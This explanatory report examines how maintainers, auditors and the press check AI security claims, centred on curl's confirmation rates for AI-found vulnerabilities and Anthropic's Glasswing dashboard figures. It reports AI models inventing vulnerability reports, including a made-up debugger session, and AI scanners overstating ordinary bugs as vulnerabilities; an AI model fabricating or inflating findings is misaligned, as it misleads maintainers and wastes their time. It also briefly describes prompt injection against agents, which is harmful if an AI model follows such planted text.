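# Who checks security claims about AI, and how well: maintainers, auditors and the press

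## What does it mean to check a security claim about AI?

Companies, researchers and governments regularly publish security claims about AI. They may say that an attacker can hijack an AI product, that a model has found thousands of flaws in other people's software, that criminals used a chatbot to break into a company, or that a new model is safe to release. Whoever publishes such a claim usually holds most of the evidence for it, and often gains if the public believes it. Checking the claim means that someone else examines that evidence, or produces new evidence, and reaches their own verdict. Software security has a routine for this that is much older than today's AI models, and many of the figures now quoted about AI come from it.

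A bug is any defect in software, and a vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could use to cause harm. A finding is one reported flaw, before anyone has decided whether it is real. The maintainer is the person who runs a software project and decides what gets fixed. The vendor is the company that makes and sells the product with the reported flaw.

### Four kinds of claim

Most claims that an AI product has a flaw concern agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a shell or a browser, to carry out tasks with little supervision. The typical flaw is prompt injection, in which someone places text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The vendor can check such a claim from its own code and logs, but an outsider needs the same version of the product and a proof of concept, meaning code or steps that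 trigger the vulnerability. A model does not respond the same way every time, so one success shows only that the attack is possible, and it takes many runs to learn how often it works. The vendor may also have changed the model on its servers since the claim was made, in which case a failed attempt is weak evidence against the claim.

When the claim is that an AI tool found flaws in other software, the maintainer can run the proof of concept against the code, and if the code is public, so can anyone else. This can show that the flaw is real, but not that an AI found it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that how a reporter found a problem rarely matters to the people who must fix it. He adds in *High-Quality Chaos* that reporters rarely mention which model they used. A checker needs the prompts,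 the logs and access to the model to establish what the AI did and how much a human expert helped.

The evidence for a claim that someone used AI in an attack is split between the AI company and the victim. The company has the account logs, which show what the user asked for and what the model returned, and the victim has the traces on its network. An outsider normally has neither, and to check the claim needs at least something that links the two, such as a sample of the malicious code or a victim who confirms the date.

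To claim that a model or a safeguard is safe is to claim that no attack on it will succeed. A single successful attack refutes this, but testers can't prove it by failing to find one. Auditors and government institutes can test the claim if the developer gives them enough time and access to the model with the same safeguards users will encounter. It also helps if the developer shares the results of its own tests. The testers' findings then apply only to the attacks they tried, at the level of effort they could put in.

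### The life of one report

Most people who find vulnerabilities follow coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainer privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The CNCF, a foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other open-source infrastructure software, divides handling vulnerabilities into four stages: scanning for them, triage (sorting real reports from false ones and serious ones from minor ones), developing and releasing a fix, and getting users to install it.

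An ordinary flaw in curl illustrates the stages. On 14 May 2026 Joshua Rogers of AISLE, an AI security firm, reported a password leak, according to *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), curl's security advisory (a public notice of a vulnerability and its fix). curl can read passwords from a file called .netrc. If a user typed an address that included a username but no password, and the file had no entry for that username, curl could use a different user's password for the same site.

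Maintainers first have to decide whether the defect is real and whether it is a security matter. To show that it is real, they want a good proof of concept. The CNCF describes proofs of concept that fail because an AI model copies part of a program and attacks the copy, without showing that the program itself is vulnerable. Whether the defect is a security matter depends on the project's threat model, its statement of which attackers and harms it defends against. For example, if a program already requires full administrator rights, a user who performs administrator actions with it has not exploited a vulnerability.

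curl accepted the report. It reserved a catalogue number for the flaw on 19 May, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) records. On 17 June it told a closed mailing list of operating-system distributors, so that they could prepare their own updates under embargo, the period in which a reported vulnerability is kept secret. On 24 June, 41 days after the report, it released the fixed version and the advisory together. (Since then curl has moved reports of low and medium severity into its public tracker, so a similar report today would probably skip the private phase.) Users of the Ubuntu operating system got the fix from Ubuntu, which had patched both of its affected releases by 9 July.

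AISLE's *CVE-2026-8926* page is labeled "Discovered by AISLE" and, like curl's advisory, lists Rogers as the finder. Neither page shows how much of the search an AI performed.

The organisations that handled the flaw disagreed widely about its severity, a rating of how much harm a vulnerability could do, usually low, medium, high or critical. curl rated it Low. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926* page gives it 4.8 out of 10 and also shows a second score of 9.1. The second score comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. WatchStack's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) lists it under a source identifier that CIRCL's published data shows as CISA's. Both scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a formula that turns answers about an attack into a number. Red Hat answered that the attack is complicated, needs some existing access and the user's participation, and exposes secrets. CISA answered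 that it is simple, needs neither access nor participation, and also lets the attacker alter data. The advisory fits Red Hat's answers better, since the leak depends on what the user has stored in a file and how the user types an address. A reporter who quoted only the 9.1 could therefore mislead readers, even though the quotation was accurate. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) shows both "9.1 · Critical" and a low priority, and cites curl's own rating as the reason for the priority.

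### What a CVE establishes

The number in those titles is a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. No central laboratory tests the entries. More than 500 organisations can assign numbers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), and many of them number the flaws in their own products, as curl does. The organisation closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign a number under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide for itself. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme's secretariat, accepts requests directly from finders when a maker is unwilling or cannot be reached.

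Assigning a CVE requires only modest proof. The assigner should have "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists and should expect it to become public. If the assigner cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should "err on the side of assignment". A fix is not required. A CVE therefore shows that an authorised organisation judged a flaw to be a vulnerability and gave it a shared name. It does not show that the flaw is serious, that anyone has exploited it, or that an AI found it. Speakers at a July forum on AI-enabled discovery held by the CVE Program (2026) similarly said that the catalogue identifies vulnerabilities and leaves users to decide which to repair first.

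The rules also forbid an assigner to refuse a number solely because the product is an AI system. But they call most strongly for publication when the flaw could cause significant harm or when other people must act on it. A vendor that repairs its own servers overnight can argue that neither condition applies, and the vendor is the first to make that judgement about its own product.

MITRE has sided both with and against maintainers on whether a defect deserves a CVE. In December 2025 curl fixed a defect in how it matched website names against security certificates, but decided that the conditions for an attack were too far-fetched to deserve a CVE. The reporter appealed. MITRE asked curl for its reasons several times and sided with the project on 24 June 2026, as Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute*. In an earlier case, MITRE insisted on a CVE even though Stenberg was telling database companies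 that the issue was not a security problem. Maintainers also change their minds. Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability in April 2026 and then withdrew it as "just a bug", according to his weekly letter of 18 April.

For these reasons, the catalogue is a poor way to count vulnerabilities. It gained 48,175 entries in 2025, and Jericho (2026) argues in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* that at least 4,000 of them do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. Jericho compares the catalogue with VulnDB, a commercial database that includes more than 116,000 vulnerabilities with no CVE. The text was a draft for Flashpoint, which sells VulnDB and gains when the free catalogue looks incomplete. Still, double counting and omission are to be expected when the rules favour assignment in doubtful cases and leave the work to hundreds of separate organisations.

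### Levels of checking

The weakest support for a claim is the claimant's word. Even if a company describes its findings in detail and is right, a reader can only judge whether the account is consistent.

The next step up is a reviewer paid by the claimant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has outside security firms examine what Claude finds in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Such reviews produce a true positive rate, which in this field means the share of reviewed findings that the reviewer judged real. Anthropic's version also counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will not fix. A paid firm can see confidential details that other outsiders cannot. But its client may choose which findings it sees, and the firm does not have to maintain the software afterwards.

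The maintainer's acceptance counts for more, because the maintainer knows what the program should do and usually has no stake in the claimant's success. The confirmation rate is the share of reported vulnerabilities that the maintainer accepts as vulnerabilities. But maintainers also have reasons to reject reports, since each acceptance brings them work and perhaps embarrassment. Stenberg openly considers the burden on others too. He estimates that curl has around thirty billion installations, so every CVE creates work for security teams all over the world. Maintainers who reason this way will confirm fewer marginal cases than those who don't.

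A shipped fix shows that somebody thought the code was worth changing, but not that the defect was a vulnerability or that the repair is complete. For example, curl also fixed the certificate bug that it refused to give a vulnerability number. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a patch can block the one attack the reporter supplied and leave the underlying flaw open. He cites PatchBench, a test of AI-written repairs in which the difference between blocking the attack and fixing the flaw is large. The best AI agent solved 59% of 213 tasks when each patch had to close the vulnerability itself and leave the program working.

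The strongest check is unpaid independent replication, in which someone with no tie to the claimant repeats the test to see whether the result recurs. Few people do this, because it takes time and sometimes requires a model that the public cannot use. Re-analysis takes less work. A critic examines a study's data and methods to see whether its conclusion follows. This can discredit a conclusion without new experiments, but it cannot show that the data were sound.

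These levels are ordered roughly by how independent the checker is from the claimant, and a claim can skip levels. Claims about attacks and about safety mostly lack two of them, because there is usually no maintainer to accept the finding and no patch to inspect. That leaves little between a paid review and a full replication.

### One hundred reports, four percentages

The following numbers are invented. A company runs an AI tool on a large open-source project and sends the maintainers 100 reports, each with one finding. Ninety describe real defects. Fifty of those are vulnerabilities under the project's threat model. Thirty of the fifty get a CVE, and ten of the thirty have been fixed so far.

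| Share of the 100 reports | What it counts | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Real defects | How often does the tool point at something that is wrong with the code? |
| 50% | Vulnerabilities under the threat model | How often do the maintainers agree that it is a security problem? |
| 30% | Findings with a CVE | How many have entered the public catalogue? |
| 10% | Findings fixed so far | How much of this has been repaired? |

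All four percentages are true. The company will probably advertise the 90, and a maintainer tired of reading reports may quote the 50 and say that half of them were not vulnerabilities. Someone who wants to argue that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than people fix them will pick the 10. The 10 also needs a date, because it will rise as the maintainers work through the reports.

The same ten fixes can be reported as 10% of the reports, 20% of the vulnerabilities or a third of the CVEs, and all three figures are true. Suppose also that the tool first produced 1,000 findings and the company sent only the 100 that looked best. The 90% figure would then measure the tool and the company's selection together, and it would not show how many of the other 900 findings were real. Duplicates also affect the count. If 20 of the 90 reports repeat defects described in the others, the project has 70 defects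 to repair, although a reviewer could fairly mark all 90 reports as real.

None of these figures measures how many flaws the tool missed, because they are all calculated from its reports, and a missed flaw has no report. With the same 100 reports, the tool could have found 83% of the project's vulnerabilities, if there were 60 in all, or 10%, if there were 500.

To estimate how many flaws a tool missed, a checker needs information from outside the tool's reports. The checker can run the tool on code with planted or catalogued flaws, or compare two separate searches of the same code. Suppose the tool finds 50 vulnerabilities and a second team finds 40, of which 20 are also among the tool's 50. The tool has then caught half of what the second team found, and if it caught half of everything, the project contains about 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 vulnerabilities. This estimate assumes that the searches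 are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI tools. Stenberg receives detailed duplicates from different reporters, which suggests that similar tools find the same flaws. The more two searches overlap for that reason, the further the estimate falls below the true number.

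## How often do maintainers confirm vulnerabilities reported by AI tools?

curl keeps one of the fullest public records of how maintainers judge such reports. In spring 2026, when almost every report it received involved AI, its maintainers accepted about 15% of them as vulnerabilities. In November they accepted 11% of a large batch from Anthropic, and most of the other findings in that batch were ordinary bugs. Few other projects publish both the number of reports they received and the number they accepted. Comparisons with curl therefore rest mostly on counts of fixes and on what maintainers say about their work.

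### From invented reports to real bugs

Until the end of January 2026, curl paid rewards for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a platform that many companies and software projects use to receive them. During 2025, people increasingly sent in reports that AI models had made up. Stenberg (2026) examines one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The function it described as faulty did not exist, the crash never happened, and the AI had invented the debugger session that supposedly showed it. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* that curl received twelve reports through HackerOne in one week of December and confirmed none. Better reports also reached the project that week, some by email, and led to a new CVE.

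curl stopped paying on 1 February. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to send in "made up lies", and said that the project would go on banning and publicly ridiculing people who did. curl also moved its reporting to GitHub, which turned out to be a mistake. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that invented reports were no longer a problem. curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025 and confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. The share describing real bugs that were not vulnerabilities had also grown.

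Ending the rewards probably explains little of the change, though it may have driven away some people who sent invented reports. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Django, Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. curl's decision could hardly have caused that, so better AI models are the likelier explanation. Invented reports still turn up occasionally, and curl banned a reporter over one in August 2026, according to Stenberg's letter of 14 August.

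The number of confirmed vulnerabilities then grew because curl received more reports. In mid-April, Stenberg noted that curl was receiving one report every 20 hours on average. At a confirmation rate of 15%, that means a new vulnerability every five or six days. By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). In April he expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in June he raised the forecast to more than 70. Stenberg wrote that the project had confirmed 81 by 17 November, although it had accepted no reports in July.

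### What curl accepted from individual tools

Reports from the public come from many tools, used by people of varying skill. Batches from a single tool or firm are easier to interpret, but most are small.

| Source of the findings | Findings | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE, October 2025 | 809 | no separate count | about 15% |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
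| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 | 1 (5%) | no exact count |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 within days (21%) | no exact count |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 41 (91%) |

Two AI code scanners listed 809 possible issues in curl. Its maintainers worked through the whole list and fixed about 15% (roughly 120), according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. This 15% includes problems of every kind, so it can't be compared with the 15–16% from April 2026, which counts only vulnerabilities.

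Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because, it said, the model was dangerously good at finding security flaws. The Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access, but he never received it, and someone who already had access scanned curl for him instead. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* describes the results, which he received on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", though only the AI had confirmed them at that point. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of the five as a vulnerability, with low severity. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug.

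The same scan reported about twenty other bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false positives. Mythos was thus much better at recognising bugs than at judging whether they were vulnerabilities.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", because tools that curl had used earlier led to more fixes. Five findings are weak support for such a broad conclusion, since one more confirmed finding would have doubled the confirmation rate from 20% to 40%. The earlier tools also had more and easier bugs to find, as Stenberg points out. He still considers AI tools significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser.

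A month later an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using OpenAI's models. curl's maintainers accepted one of the 22 issues he reported as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. This 5% confirmation rate may understate the firm's accuracy, since it gave the issues different severities and may not have presented all of them as vulnerabilities.

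AISLE's figure comes from the company itself. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that curl had received 29 findings from AISLE by 25 August and accepted six (21%) within days, all at low severity. The maintainers had not finished reviewing the 29 when Fort published, so 21% is a minimum, and the final rate may have ended up much higher. In October AISLE announced that one audit of curl had produced 24 CVEs, 18 of which were published that day. If all 24 came from the original 29 findings, curl accepted 83%. But AISLE may have sent more findings in the meantime, and we can't calculate a rate without the final number.

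### The 45 findings of November 2026

OSS Scanner is a free Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the service uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends maintainers proposed fixes with the findings. A curl maintainer signed the project up in late October. On 5 November, curl received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one medium-severity and 44 low-severity. Anthropic also sent 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs, which curl had not yet analysed two weeks later.

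Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The five vulnerabilities include the one that Anthropic had rated medium. The fix proposed in the "completely wrong" finding would have replaced correct code in curl with a version that introduced the vulnerability described in the finding.

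The vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs together make 41 findings, so 91% of the batch were real problems. However, 89% of the claimed vulnerabilities were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

About 43% of the ordinary reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be "just a bug", and 15–16% of those it received in April were vulnerabilities. Together, a little under 60% described a real problem, compared with 91% for OSS Scanner, though the sum is approximate because the two shares come from different parts of the year. But the ordinary reports contained a larger share of vulnerabilities than Anthropic's batch did.

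That last difference may be due more to curl than to OSS Scanner. By November the maintainers had begun to tighten their standard for low severity and were dismissing more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs. All five accepted findings were low severity, so the whole batch fell in the range where the standard had changed. If the maintainers had accepted just two more of the 36 bugs, the confirmation rate would have been 15.6%, the same as in April. Only a second review of the 36 under the old standard could show how many would have passed.

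For this reason, confirmation rates from different months are not directly comparable, even within one project. Weekly counts are too small to help much. curl confirmed one of nine reports in the week of Stenberg's 27 December 2025 letter, one of seven in the week of his 11 April 2026 letter, and one of seven in the week of his 8 August 2026 letter. These results could reflect a steady rate near 15%, or a considerable rise or fall.

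OSS Scanner had also found a much more serious flaw in curl before the project signed up. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours. It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. If someone uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could fill that memory with its own data and make curl run the attacker's code. curl rated the flaw high rather than critical because the attack required an upload of about the right size and a precise pattern of memory use on the victim's machine, and an attempt would most likely end in a crash. The project brought its next release forward by two weeks to ship the fix. curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026).

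Adding this flaw to the November batch would raise the confirmation rate only from 11% to 13% (six of 46). Yet it mattered more to curl's users than the 45 later findings, none of which the maintainers rated above low severity. A confirmation rate gives every finding the same weight, so it is a better measure of how much of the maintainers' time a tool wastes than of how useful the tool is.

### Where a bug becomes a vulnerability

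A certificate bug that curl fixed in December 2025 without giving it a CVE shows how maintainers distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and some certificates cover every name that ends in, say, ".example.com". curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for "https://.example.com/", which has nothing before the dot. The code was at fault, but the internet's naming system does not allow such an address, so an attacker would usually need access to the victim's own machine to make it lead anywhere. The attacker would also have to run an impostor site with a matching certificate. Stenberg calls cases like this "lower than LOW".

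AI tools produce many such cases. curl's programming library has a great many options, and AI models keep trying combinations until something unexpected happens. Stenberg objects that no real application would use many of these combinations. Others fail every time, so a programmer who tried one would notice at once. To recognise this, a tool has to know how people use curl, and the source code contains little information about that. This probably explains much of the gap between the 91% and the 11%.

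Stenberg notes that human reporters also misjudge whether a bug is a vulnerability. They mostly overstate the problem, and he says a researcher who understates one is "basically unheard of". Finders get public credit for a CVE but usually little for a bug report, so a person who passes on an AI's findings has no strong reason to correct exaggerations.

Maintainers can't set the threshold for accepting a report as high as they like. curl's team discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but reporters could appeal, and the real vulnerabilities among them would get CVEs anyway. The project settled for declining more of the reports where it sees no harm to any user.

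### Firefox, Node.js, Linux and the MDASH pilot

In spring 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox that it credited to Mythos, a far higher number than curl's. Mozilla runs Firefox, so the maintainer confirmed these findings, not just the model. But the count leaves out any findings that Mozilla rejected, so it can't give a confirmation rate. It also depends on what Mozilla counts as a vulnerability. Under its strict standard, curl counted only five vulnerabilities in its November batch, but a project that fixed every real problem in that batch could report 41 fixes.

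*Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a press report, draws on internal documents about Microsoft's review of early results from Mythos. The model had identified hundreds of bugs, many of them critical, in more than a dozen Microsoft products, including Teams and SharePoint. Microsoft reviews the findings about its own products, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the code. Readers can therefore learn that the company took the findings seriously, but not what share it rejected.

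The evidence for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, is one triager's account. Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) describes 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI, plus three to five duplicates. More often than not, the triager has to explain that the reported behaviour is outside the software's threat model. The triager uses an AI agent to examine the reports and write long replies to the reporters' AI, and repeatedly challenges the agent's conclusions.

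The triager does not say what share of the reports turn out to be vulnerabilities. But according to the newsletter, the triager has changed standards much as curl did. After accepting too many doubtful reports in the past, the triager now demands far more evidence and would rather push back too hard than let another false report through. This will sometimes keep out a real vulnerability, so a maintainer's rejection isn't proof that a finding was false.

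There is also little public evidence of confirmation rates for the Linux kernel. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". He argued that treating them as secret only produces more duplicates, because the reporters cannot see each other's reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, wrote in August that he was seeing the same strong results from AISLE as curl was. Neither gave numbers. The kernel would be hard to compare with curl in any case, because its CVE team assigns a CVE to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Many of curl's 36 "just bugs" could have become CVEs under such a policy.

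GitHub and its owner Microsoft tested whether more checking before sending reports would help. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). "Thousands" implies at least 2,000, so they reported at most about 5% of the findings.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes a Microsoft and GitHub trial on AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the remaining problems by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project.

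This work is needed because checking findings costs much more than scanning for them. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a firm that sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, an engineer's time to review them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. In the MDASH pilot, the companies bore most of the cost of checking. A maintainer of ImageMagick said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour, and that the verified reports made the work much more efficient.

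By 15 November, the six projects had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws (56%) and released 14 of the fixes. The 56% is a minimum for the share of reports that described real problems, not a confirmation rate, because it doesn't separate the reports that maintainers rejected from those still waiting.

curl's record shows how far apart fixes and confirmations can be. Thirteen days after Anthropic's email, its maintainers had dealt with all but eleven of the 41 real problems. That is 30 of the 45 findings, or 67%, which is a larger share than in the MDASH pilot, even though curl accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities.

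### Why the results differ

How many vulnerabilities an AI tool finds depends heavily on who has searched the code before. AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl when Mythos first scanned it, so Mythos was likely to find few more. Microsoft's products contain decades-old code, which may partly explain why Mythos found so much there. But a project's age alone is a poor guide to how much a tool will find. curl is thirty years old, but its developers have written and rewritten each line of its present code about four times on average.

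The choice of tool seems to matter too. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then sent its 29 findings, and Fort described the outcome as "six to zero". The comparison is stronger because Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE ran its search, and because curl's maintainers decided which findings counted. AISLE had also been searching curl since 2025, so it did not have the advantage of examining the code for the first time.

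But the score compares particular searches, and Fort does not give the computing cost or the amount of human work behind any of them. Three weeks after Stenberg's post, Anthropic reported the high-severity flaw it had found with OSS Scanner. In November the scanner found five more vulnerabilities in code that AISLE had just audited. Results evidently depend a good deal on how someone sets up and runs a model, so a single unsuccessful run is weak evidence of what the same model could find.

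The same AI tool could also have a high confirmation rate at Mozilla and a low one at curl because the two projects have different threat models. A browser like Mozilla's Firefox runs code from every website its user visits, so a memory error that a web page can trigger is usually a vulnerability. curl mostly carries out commands that its user or a programmer has chosen, and many of its bugs cause trouble only if that person does something unusual.

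Ties between projects and toolmakers may affect the results too. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits AISLE with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found, and describes a cooperation unlike any curl has had with another security organisation. AISLE's employees have also contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. People who work this closely with the maintainers learn what the maintainers regard as a vulnerability, which should reduce the number of reports that are rejected. The maintainers may also be more willing to accept doubtful reports from a trusted partner, and the published counts cannot separate the two effects. All six MDASH projects had financial ties to the toolmaker, Microsoft, through money they had received from a GitHub fund. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model together with the results.

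Anthropic scanned curl for free, and Stenberg's team rejected 40 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg thanked the company for the scan but said the excitement about Mythos was marketing. He is now considering leaving the OSS Scanner programme if the findings remain so trivial.

Stenberg and some of the other maintainers have a commercial reason to keep the count of vulnerabilities low, because they sell support for curl and their customers pay partly for secure releases. But the team also sells older versions of curl with security fixes added, as Stenberg (2026) mentions in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, and that product becomes more valuable as the number of vulnerabilities grows. curl posted all 45 of Anthropic's findings in its public issue tracker, where anyone can examine each decision, and the maintainers have said that they will reassess a finding if someone makes a convincing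 objection.

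## How well do Anthropic's Glasswing figures hold up?

The service that sent curl 45 findings in November grew out of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's much larger effort to find vulnerabilities with its Claude models. Glasswing has publicly reported tens of thousands of findings. The counts mostly hold up, but people often draw conclusions from them that they don't support. The best-known figure, a true positive rate of 94.2%, covers about a sixth of the findings from open-source software. It measures how often a reviewer hired by Anthropic thought a flaw was real. Maintainers accept flaws as vulnerabilities much less often. Some of the best-known criticism of Glasswing misreads the same figures.

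### How the project works

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, so they could search their own software for bugs before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions about 50 partners. In October Anthropic merged the project with its programme for vetted security professionals, as Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

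The partners check the findings in their own products, and outsiders see little of that work. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself (more than 1,000 by May) and tracks the results on a public dashboard. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only this open-source part.

The open-source search begins with candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produces, before any triage. Anthropic passes some of them to six outside security firms it has engaged. A firm reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. In May Anthropic said it had done a small number of these checks itself. The maintainer then decides whether to fix the flaw and whether to publish an advisory.

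Anthropic sends other reports straight to the maintainer without having a firm check them. In May it labelled these as sent to maintainers "at their request". By November it had dropped those words from the label, and in the text beside it described such requests as only one reason for skipping the firms. Over those months the number of direct reports rose from 1,129 to 3,225, but their share of all reports fell from 71% to 63% because the firms also worked through more findings.

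### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The latest version of Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave that version's totals on 30 November. The table compares it with the first version, from 22 May.

| Step | 22 May | 2 November | What the November figure amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
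| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by the firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid by the firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
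| Patched | 97 | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

Anthropic describes the 5,087 reports as vulnerabilities that it has "disclosed", which can mislead in two ways. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, noticed in May that "disclosed" here means reported privately to a maintainer (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Some of the reports may also not be real vulnerabilities, since no firm has checked the 3,225 direct reports, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives.

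"Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer replied, possibly to reject the report. The share of reports with a reply has fallen from 91% to 71% since May, probably in part because maintainers now receive so many reports.

The firms have also confirmed far more flaws (6,009) than Anthropic has reported (1,862). Maintainers already knew about some of the other 4,147, but Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

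Critics often divide the number of patches by the number of candidates, which understates the share of reported flaws that were fixed. For November that gives 1.7%, but the denominator includes almost 33,000 candidates that no maintainer has received. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a hostile account from a security blog, compares 75 fixes with 23,019 findings, which implies that 0.3% were patched. The 75 fixes were for high- and critical-severity flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 530, so the patched share was 14%, which is still low.

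### What the 94.2% measures

The sixth of the candidates that the firms reviewed was not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe. In the May figures, findings that Claude had rated high or critical made up 27% of all candidates but about 92% of those reviewed. This doesn't necessarily make the rate of valid findings too high. The firms had also reviewed about 150 milder findings by May, and they judged roughly 94% of those valid. That is a small sample, and nobody has published how Anthropic chose it. There is no rate for the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed by November.

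The 94.2% rate also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic says this is because the firms judge a finding before the maintainer sees it, so they can't know what the maintainer will decide. Including these bugs is reasonable for measuring how often Claude points to a real defect, but it makes the rate a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities maintainers would recognise.

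In the curl batch, 91% of the findings were real problems but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The batch had not gone through the firms, and curl's standard is strict, so the result doesn't generalize to the 680 projects on the dashboard. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

The rate has also risen by more than new reviews alone can explain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for 26 August, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, leaving 432 unconfirmed. By 2 November they had reviewed 1,368 more, but the number unconfirmed had fallen to 367. Even if every newly reviewed finding was confirmed, at least 65 of the earlier 432 must have been reclassified as confirmed or removed from the count. Without that change, the rate could not have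 exceeded 93.2%.

There may be a harmless explanation, such as a firm that was undecided in August reaching a verdict later, or a firm changing its mind after seeing a better proof of concept. But if Anthropic removed withdrawn findings from the number reviewed, the rate would rise whenever it withdrew a mistaken finding. Its list of changes between updates covers several other totals but not this one. The difference is only about one percentage point, but it affects the figure that Anthropic's readers quote most.

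### VulnCheck's reading of the ledger

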